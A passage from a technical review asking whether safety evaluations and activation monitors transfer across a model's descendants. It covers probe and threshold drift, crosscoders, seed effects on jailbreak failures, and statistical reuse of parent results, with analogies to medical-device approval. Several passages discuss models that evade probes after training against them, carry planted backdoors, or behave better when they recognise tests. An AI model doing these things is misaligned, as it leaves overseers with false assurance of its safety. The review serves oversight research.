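Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, turned by similar amounts. If rotation were the only cause of loss, the fraction of the separation between classes that a probe kept would equal the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their scores. The angle was therefore a poor predictor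 of whether a probe still worked.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan trained probes for four properties on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and retested them after up to 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 comparisons across all probes and layers.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
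|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Based on these figures, a probe trained on A2 would probably work on its quantised copy, but A1's probe may not work on the customer's fine-tuned version.

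The damage also depended on the property. Probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of comparisons, and probes for harmful requests did so in 36%. Probes trained on XSTest, a set of prompts that contrasts safe but alarming questions with unsafe ones, lost that much in only 8%. Tsatsos also trained on XSTest, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

They also measured activations at different token positions. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan used the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives some reason to think the position matters. It tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their final versions. The probes transferred with little loss at positions within the text, but only partly at the position where the answer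 forms. In Gemma 3 4B, they hardly transferred at all at that position on one set of texts.

The probes in Duan's study lost AUC mostly because the information they read had moved, as in the rotation example. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 comparisons where Duan tried this. An easier repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix A that maps new activations back to old ones, and gave the old probe Ah instead of the new activation h. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a low bar (recovering half of the loss or getting above 0.70). For personal data and harmful requests, the repaired AUC was close to the original.

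Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its original performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. So the drop was only partly due to the old probe becoming less compatible with the model.

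A model's internals may change most when a base model becomes an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across four training stages of OLMo models. The directions from the three stages after pre-training were almost the same, with cosines of at least 0.998, but their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. If A1 and A2 follow this pattern, a probe should carry over more easily from A1 to A2 than from B to A1.

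### A working probe with the wrong threshold

The AUC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs, but a deployed probe also needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1 to the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

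A model update can change a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public updates. When Mistral-7B v0.1 became a chat model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

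The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of their 18 main comparisons and at least halved in one. By Duan's AUC criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale. In a separate experiment on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on safety data changed the false-alarm rate more than the same amount of fine-tuning on general instructions. This is a problem for developers, who may most want to keep their monitors just after trying to make a model safer.

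A deployer who has kept the original harmless prompts and has access to the new model's activations can restore the false-alarm rate by running those prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. This worked in all nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report it. It needs no new labels, but it can't fix a probe that no longer ranks prompts correctly.

A probe's score is also weaker evidence once developers have used the probe in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that if developers train a model to lower a fixed probe's score, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. If A2's developer had trained A2 to lower its score on A1's sycophancy probe, a low score would be very weak evidence that A2 flatters less.

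### Steering directions

A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour by steering the model with it, as they do with persona vectors.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics. The researchers moved them between relatives of the same size, for example between Qwen2.5-7B, its chat version and its mathematics version, and measured

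$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{score with borrowed vectors} - \text{score with none}}{\text{score with own vectors} - \text{score with none}}$$

If a model scores 40% with no vectors, 60% with its own and 55% with another model's, the relative gain is 0.75. Most swaps produced a non-trivial gain, so the directions seem to have kept much of their effect through fine-tuning. Mathematics is easy to score, and the result may not extend to refusals or deception.

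Models of different sizes have activation lists of different lengths, so moving a direction between them requires a map. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes learning one of the form

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + p$$

so that researchers can find a steering vector in a small model and use it in a large one. Researchers have had some success with maps between sizes. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), they built a map from the vectors that each model uses to turn activations into tokens. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights mostly had similar effects in the model with 8 billion. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. They worked reasonably well on most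 datasets but not on programming code or on identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features solved this, so the features had carried over even where the old probes had not.

Without a map, belonging to the same product family helps very little. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the number-sequence experiment with a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher. Students that started from the same 7B model named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In students of four other sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Steering directions also predicted text most reliably when the text came from the same model as the direction.

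The same limit applies to detecting hidden triggers. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who found a direction that revealed when a planted backdoor was active. It also worked on models with other hidden goals, but only those with the same base model. In McCann's separately trained Pythia runs, steering vectors even had the opposite of their intended effect.

### Reusing a parent's feature dictionary

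A sparse autoencoder covers thousands of features at once, so reusing one on a new model could show changes that nobody thought to build a probe for. Reuse works better for some models than others. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied base models' autoencoders to the corresponding chat models. For Mistral-7B, the reused autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. For the first 2-billion-weight Gemma, the reused autoencoder reconstructed the activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026), whom Tsatsos also cites, found that reused autoencoders were 7% to 8% worse at reconstruction in three other model families. The old features were still relevant but fired in different patterns.

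Some researchers track training in this way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps one dictionary fixed and defines a feature's drift as the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

A positive value means reinforcement learning amplified the feature, and a negative value means it suppressed the feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) justifies such methods by noting that the dictionary never changes, so any change in its output must come from the model. That is true, but the model can change without gaining or losing a feature. In the rotation example, a feature that fires along (1, 0) would drop from 0.9 to zero and appear suppressed, although the model had lost nothing.

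An intervention can help tell these cases apart. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that only a small subset of features shifted much. The researchers then set the most-shifted features to zero, a few at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. They concluded that the shifted features were tied to specific abilities.

### Crosscoders

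A dictionary trained only on A1 has no entry for anything A2 learned from scratch. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a base model and the chat model trained from it, the reconstructions for a text x are

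$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The number f_j(x), which says how strongly feature j fires, is the same for both models, and the encoder computes it from the activations of both. But each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. Training minimises

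$$L = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The first two terms penalise poor reconstructions. The last is an L1 sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets its strength.

If a feature is useful for reconstructing only the chat model, its decoder vector for the base model should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by the relative lengths, or norms, of the two vectors:

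$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

This value is 1 for a feature with no base vector, 0 for one with no chat vector, and 0.5 when the norms are equal. Minder and colleagues count features with values above 0.9 as "chat-only", below 0.1 as "base-only", and from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

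The sparsity penalty can make features look "chat-only" when the base model also has them. One way this happens is complete shrinkage, where the penalty reduces a feature's base norm to zero. In an invented example, a feature fires with strength 1 and contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.5 to the base model's. With λ = 1, the base norm d that minimises (0.5 − d)² + d is zero, and the chat norm d that minimises (1 − d)² + d is 0.5. Δ_norm is then 1, so the feature looks new although the base model already had half as much of it.

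The other way is latent decoupling, in which a concept present in both models can be split into two features that always fire together, one with only a chat vector and the other with only a base vector. The pair incurs exactly the same penalty as a single shared feature, so training does not favor merging them.

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

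$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the invented example, the multiples are 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the base model and 1/0.5 = 2 for the chat model, so the ratio is correctly 0.5, since the base model has half as much of the feature. To tell the two errors apart, they also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses.

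The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest features across a batch of texts instead of applying a penalty. Training no longer pushes weak but useful vectors to zero, and it discourages duplicates because they take up places that other features could fill.

The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The penalty version labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the latent scaling test. Most of BatchTopK's chat-only features passed, including features for refusals, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings.

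To test whether the features also affected the output, they added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Among the top 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half ranked most chat-specific by Δ_norm closed 50% of the gap near the start of replies, and the other half closed 6%. In the penalty version, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

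Even with every feature included, the gap over whole replies shrank by only 59%, so the dictionaries missed much of what distinguished the two models. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new situations. If A2 kept A1's refusal feature but stopped using it for requests about cyberattacks, a crosscoder might still classify the feature as shared.

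Other designs fix in advance which features the models may share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model and forces their decoder vectors for the other model to be exactly zero. Because these zeros are imposed, they are not evidence that the models differ. A concept could also still end up in both reserved sets. The method is meant to work even for models with different architectures, including models from different families. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead forces 6% of features to be shared. Its comparison shows whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected a shared feature, which is more informative for safety than a list of features that both models have.

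### Dictionaries that change and models that change

A1's and A2's dictionaries may differ because of randomness in how the dictionaries were trained, rather than because the models differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An investigator comparing two such dictionaries might report that most of the model's features had vanished, even though the model had not changed.

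The missing features may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. Together, they tend to lie in the same region of activation space from one dictionary to the next, so the dictionaries may be dividing up that region differently.

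Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than those that keep only the top features. BatchTopK, the remedy for false "new" features, is one of the latter methods, so it might make crosscoders less reproducible, although nobody in these studies tested that. A sensible control is to train the dictionary or crosscoder several times on the same models and trust only the differences that recur.

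Retraining a model is another source of variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to the Pythia models, making ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared performance, internal representations and the course of training, and found that language modelling was largely stable, with some exceptions.

Safety behaviour is less stable when we look at individual prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with about a billion weights each. They used 25 sets of pre-training data, three pre-training seeds for each set, and two seeds for the safety training that followed. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. These are the average correlations between two models' results:

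| What the two models share | Correlation, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, in separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Two models trained from the same base therefore fail on nearly the same prompts. Using the same data in separate runs increases this overlap surprisingly little. The researchers repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed, and each new model was only slightly more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed was, presumably because small numerical differences between computers had grown during training. Descent from the same weights predicts which prompts a model fails on far better than a shared training recipe does.

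The choice of pre-training data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in overall failure rate, the pre-training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though these estimates are imprecise. Other work has also found that the fine-tuning seed can change the overall rate. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. If A2 scored 0.09 better than A1, a developer would have to repeat the training with other seeds to know whether the new method caused the improvement.

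### What would show that a feature has persisted

Suppose evaluators want to show that the feature behind A1's sycophancy is still at work in A2. They would need to match three things:

- **Location:** A1's direction should separate flattering answers from candid ones in A2 about as well as a direction found in A2 from scratch. If this requires a map between the models, the evaluators should fit it on neutral text, so that the map itself doesn't learn to detect flattery.
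- **Causal effect:** adding the direction should increase flattery by a similar amount in both models, and removing it should reduce flattery by a similar amount.
- **Behaviour:** without any intervention, the two models should flatter at similar rates and on largely the same prompts.

Each can hold without the others. A2 might represent flattery in the same place as A1 but no longer act on it. The direction might keep its causal effect but become active only under a trigger, so ordinary tests would show no flattery. Or A2 might flatter as often as A1 through a different mechanism, which A1's probe would miss.

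| Study | Location | Causal effect | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos; Duan; Shire and Kim | Yes, with unchanged probes | No | No |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Only indirectly | Yes, by swapping vectors | Mathematics only |
| McCann | Yes, after a rotation | Yes, by steering | No safety behaviour |
| Minder and colleagues | Yes, by decoder norms | Yes, by adding features | Overall closeness of outputs, not a particular safety behaviour |
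| Chang, Kuo and colleagues | No | No | Yes, refusals prompt by prompt |

None of these studies matches all three for a single safety property. The probe studies, whose methods are closest to what companies would deploy, test only location. Their labels record whether a prompt is harmful, but a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

Checking that behaviour matches also requires running the sycophancy test on A2, which evaluators hoped to avoid. But if A1's direction passes the other two checks in A2, a probe that uses it with a new threshold could still monitor real conversations for flattery in situations that the test prompts never covered.

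## Whether a lineage can be the unit of safety assessment

Comparing models' internals doesn't yet replace testing each new version. Evaluators could instead save work by assessing a lineage as a whole, for example all the models whose weights descend from A1's, and letting each new member rely on the result. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Children start from their parents' weights.
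2. The property in question is stable under the training applied.
3. Evaluators have tested enough relatives to know how much the property varies.
4. Whoever drew the boundary of the lineage did so without looking at the results.

Therefore, what evaluators found in the tested members also holds for the untested ones, within a margin they can state.

If all four premises are true, the argument is an ordinary inference from a sample to its population. But the conclusion is only as useful as the claim about the population, and "this lineage is safe" can mean at least three things.

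### Every member, the typical member, or the process

The claim could be that every descendant of A1 stays below some limit, such as a 35% rate of sycophantic answers. A single counterexample refutes this, and anyone who can fine-tune A1 can produce one. Testing a sample supports only a weaker claim. If evaluators pick 20 existing descendants at random and all 20 pass, they can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of existing descendants would pass. The result doesn't extend to descendants that haven't been trained yet, because the sample couldn't include them.

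A claim about the typical member is easier to support, but most customers need to know about a specific model. A customer of A2 wants A2's rate. If A1's descendants average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about one in six has a rate above 40%. Similarly, in medicine, Jones, Ades and colleagues (2018) argue in *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis* that when earlier trials disagree, their average is rarely what the planners of a new trial want to know.

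The third claim is about the process, for example that the developer releases a model only after it has passed certain checks. This claim is the most promising of the three because it can cover models that don't exist yet. However, the models that go through the process are not the same as the models in the lineage. The customer's fine-tuned version and A4 descend from A1 without going through the developer's checks, while A3 may go through those checks even though it has none of A1's weights.

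A process claim also depends on how many candidates failed. If the limit is 32% on a test of 1,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of 33% will pass by luck about a quarter of the time. A developer who submits five such models has about a three in four chance of getting at least one through. Anyone relying on the process therefore needs to see the records of rejected candidates as well as released models.

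### How many fresh tests a parent's result is worth

Working out how many fresh tests an old safety record is worth is more useful than applying the record in full or discarding it. Medical statisticians do this when they reuse data from earlier patients, and *Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* calls the result the effective sample size. People often choose one of the two extremes instead, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise this "all-or-nothing" habit in the assessment of self-driving cars.

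For a parent's measured rate, used as a prediction of its child's, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2 + \dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the parent's rate, n is the number of prompts in its test, and σ is again the standard deviation of the shifts from parent to child, which we assume average zero. The denominator adds the uncertainty about how far the child has moved from its parent to the uncertainty in the parent's measured rate. The formula gives the number of fresh prompts that, if tested on the child directly, would leave us equally uncertain about its rate.

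A1's result was 30% on 10,000 prompts, so p(1 − p) is 0.21 and the sampling variance is 0.21/10,000 = 0.000021. The spreads that follow are invented for illustration. If children typically differ from their parents by 2 percentage points, σ² is 0.0004, and A1's result is equivalent to 0.21/(0.0004 + 0.000021), or about 499, fresh tests of A2. If they typically differ by 10 points, σ² is 0.01, and the result is equivalent to about 21 fresh tests.

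More distant relatives are worth less. If each generation shifts independently, the variances add up:

| Evidence about A2 comes from | Worth if σ is 2 points | Worth if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Its parent | 499 prompts | 21 prompts |
| Its grandparent or a sibling | 256 | 10 |
| An ancestor ten generations back | 52 | 2 |

The sibling is no more informative about A2 than the grandparent is, because the sibling and A2 have each moved away from their common parent by an unknown amount. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* uses a variance of the same form to predict the result of a new medical study from a single earlier one.

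Testing A1 on a million prompts instead of 10,000 would hardly help, because the result would be as informative about A2 as 525 fresh tests of A2 instead of 499. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about the effect of A2's training.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns engineers about the same problem. Uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data, and the more old data there are, the more slowly a simple calculation adjusts to the new system. Suppose a customer tests A2 on 500 new prompts and gets 100 sycophantic answers, or 20%. Pooling these with A1's 10,000 prompts gives 29.5%, which is close to A1's rate. Weighting A1's result as if it came from 499 prompts gives 25%, and weighting it as if it came from 21 gives 20.4%.

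The middle figure is also suspect. If σ were 2 points, a child at 20% would be nearly five standard deviations from the value predicted from its parent. A gap that large is a reason to doubt the assumed σ rather than to settle on a value in between.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is false for A3, so A3 needs its own assessment. Evaluators can keep such models out of the lineage by admitting only models whose descent they can document or verify.

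Where the premise is true, lineage does carry information about safety. In the jailbreak study described earlier, models from one pre-training run failed on nearly the same prompts, while the failures of models from separate runs on the same data overlapped much less. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared the effects of fine-tuning on several base models and found that the choice of base model and fine-tuning method affected safety much more than the training settings did. Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama was the most robust. Across all the fine-tuned models, however, safety did not consistently improve or decline.

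The second premise, stability, has weaker support. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

*V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports more favourable results. It ran each combination of a task and supporting software four times. Qwen3.8-27B had no harmful runs on 310 combinations where Qwen3.5-27B had at least one, and the reverse happened on only five. Claude Opus 4.8 had no harmful runs on 227 combinations where Claude Opus 4.6 had at least one, and the reverse happened on seven. Neither study establishes that the newer models started from the older ones' weights, so both are evidence about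 product families more than about descent.

Large improvements also contradict the premise that the property is stable, but a defender could adopt the weaker premise that children are no worse than their parents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show what such an assumption can contribute, using the example of a car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method considers every set of prior beliefs that fits these statements and uses the least favourable one.

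After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit of further winter driving levels off because the assumptions limit how much it can prove.

The car stays the same in the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The 90% would be hard to justify for models, since the newer model did better in only five (56%) of the nine product families compared. A defender could still restrict the premise to particular combinations of property and training. For example, quantisation barely affected probes in the studies described earlier, while harmless fine-tuning could badly weaken refusals.

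The third premise requires a good estimate of σ, which takes many relatives to obtain. Suppose evaluators test five children of A1 and find that their shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 1.2 to 5.7 points, so A1's result could be worth anywhere from about 60 to 1,300 fresh prompts. With 20 children and the same standard deviation, that range narrows to about 240 to 830.

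Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they combine a small number of studies. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, used 6,492 earlier analyses to estimate how much variation to expect in particular research settings. AI evaluators could build a similar archive of shifts between parent and child models. The 213 adapters that Yoshida and colleagues tested would be a start, but they come from outside users' fine-tuning and may be a poor guide to a developer's own retraining, which can be much more extensive.

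The fourth premise matters because leaving out a single model can make a family look far more uniform. Suppose five children of A1 have rates of 27%, 29%, 30%, 32% and 41%. Their standard deviation is about 5.4 points, which makes A1's result as informative as about 70 fresh prompts. If the developer excludes the 41% model as "really a different product", the standard deviation falls to about 2.1 points and A1's result appears as informative as about 460 fresh prompts.

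The exclusion may have an honest reason, such as a different training method. The remedy is to publish the membership rule before testing and apply it to every model. Gong and colleagues add that records should distinguish between descendants that passed a test, those that are untested, and those that are unavailable. Otherwise, an untested model may be mistaken for a safe one.

### Ten small steps

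Even a boundary drawn in good faith may have no clear end. Each new release is a close relative of the last, so there may never be an obvious moment to say that the old assessment has expired. Suppose the developer approves any release that is at most 2 percentage points more sycophantic than the one before, and each release is in fact 1 point worse:

| Release | Rate | Change from the previous release | Change from A1 |
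|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30% | – | – |
| First successor | 31% | +1 | +1 |
| Second | 32% | +1 | +2 |
| Third | 33% | +1 | +3 |
| Tenth | 40% | +1 | +10 |

All ten successors pass. If the developer instead compared each one with A1, using the same margin, the third would fail. The original rule would allow a rate of up to 50% after ten releases, while comparison with A1 never allows more than 32%.

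Chance variation also makes the small steps hard to detect. With 10,000 prompts per model, the difference between 30% and 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a one-point rise could easily be due to chance. The difference between 30% and 40% is about 15 standard errors.

The first rule fails because "similar enough" is not transitive, as an earlier section explained. The tenth successor is a descendant of A1 because descent is transitive, but anyone who concludes from this that A1's result still applies is treating similarity as transitive too.

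Real changes may go in both directions and partly cancel out. If each step were random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten steps would typically move the rate by only about 3 points. But selection can push every step the same way. In an example from Gong and colleagues, two candidate updates lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. A developer who always picks the second, perhaps because it completes more tasks, raises the rate 10 points above that average through selection alone.

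In medicine, this kind of decline is called "bio-creep". Non-inferiority trials test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a small margin, and bio-creep happens when a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) studied the margins in 174 such trials and used simulations to estimate how often a treatment that passes would be worse than the one it was compared with. Their middle scenario assumed that 69% of new treatments were worse before testing. Among those that passed, 52% were worse on average. These figures depend on that assumption and don't show that care actually declined.

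*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. For models, this would mean keeping A1 and its test, or setting an absolute limit that no release may exceed.

A fixed reference has to be acceptable in its own right. If 30% was already too sycophantic, A2 can be no worse and still be too sycophantic. The reference test also becomes outdated as new kinds of failure appear that it doesn't cover. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping old tests when introducing new ones and scoring some of the same versions on both.

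Developers also need to test the releases between the first and the newest. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models' code works and how often it is secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first but had widened in between. Comparing each release with the previous one still helps developers find when a change happened, as long as they also limit the total change from a fixed reference.

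### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Medical devices have a long record of approvals that depend on earlier approvals. Under the 510(k) pathway of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer can sell a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device can then become a predicate for later ones. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes the risk that small differences in materials, power source or intended body part build up over repeated clearances.

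These chains can rest on very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 183 descendants back to one mesh from before 1976. None of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants had clinical data in the FDA's public summaries.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined whether trouble runs in such families. They started with all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers then looked in both directions:

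- **Ancestors:** they could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall.
- **Descendants:** 104 of the devices had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 (48.1%) had a descendant with a Class I recall.

Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as devices descended from matched controls (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

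This is good evidence that an ancestor's bad record is a warning, but much weaker evidence that a clean record is reassuring, and the argument for lineages depends on the second claim. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the next device was cleared. A ban on using recalled predicates would have missed most of these cases, so someone would have had to go back to the descendants after each recall. *LLM DNA* (2025), a method for reconstructing model family trees, suggests using model lineages in the same way.

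The study doesn't show that relying on a recalled predicate causes recalls, because some kinds of device may be riskier whatever their ancestry, and matching may not completely remove this difference. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* notes that recalls probably understate how often devices cause complications.

The study also doesn't show that devices would be safer if each were assessed from scratch. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with full premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall that 510(k) devices had. Full premarket approval is for high-risk devices, so this comparison doesn't show that the 510(k) pathway is safer.

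The analogy with models is also loose. A manufacturer chooses a predicate and argues that the new device resembles it, but doesn't build the new device out of the old one. A2 began as A1, so a fault may pass between them more directly than between two devices. But further training can also change a model in ways its developer didn't plan.

### Rare failures and models that recognise tests

Ancestry helps least with rare, severe failures. Suppose A1 gives dangerous instructions on 10 of 10,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1%, and children typically differ from their parents by 0.1 percentage points. By the formula, A1's result is worth about 908 fresh prompts, on which we would expect fewer than one dangerous answer. If A1 had no failures, the formula would put p at zero and break down.

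The method used for self-driving cars can handle records without failures, but the tests must be independent enough to count separately. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies what assessors can conclude when tests may be correlated. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 requests, each worded 100 ways, they may provide little more evidence than 100 prompts would.

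A standard deviation is also a poor summary of severe failures. In a family of 100 models, 99 might barely differ from their parent while one has a planted trigger, and no one could infer that trigger from the spread among the 99.

Models that behave differently when tested are a problem for the whole argument, and Gong and colleagues note that systems may do this when they anticipate an evaluation. Suppose A1 and all its children recognise the test prompts and flatter less on them, scoring about 30% in tests but 45% in real use. The measured spread could still be 2 points, and A1's result would still be worth 499 prompts under the formula, but every prediction of real use would be 15 points too low. Testing more relatives would make evaluators more confident in the wrong figure, because the relatives share the same bias.

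Clinical trials have a similar weakness. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may show no difference between two treatments, leading researchers to conclude that the new one is no worse. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests including a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can detect a difference.

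Evaluators could add a comparable check by fine-tuning a copy of A1 to have a known fault and hide it during tests. If their tests can't distinguish this copy from A1, a similar score for A2 is little evidence that A2 has no such fault. Detecting the copy is only a minimum requirement, because a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

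## When laws and developers require a new assessment

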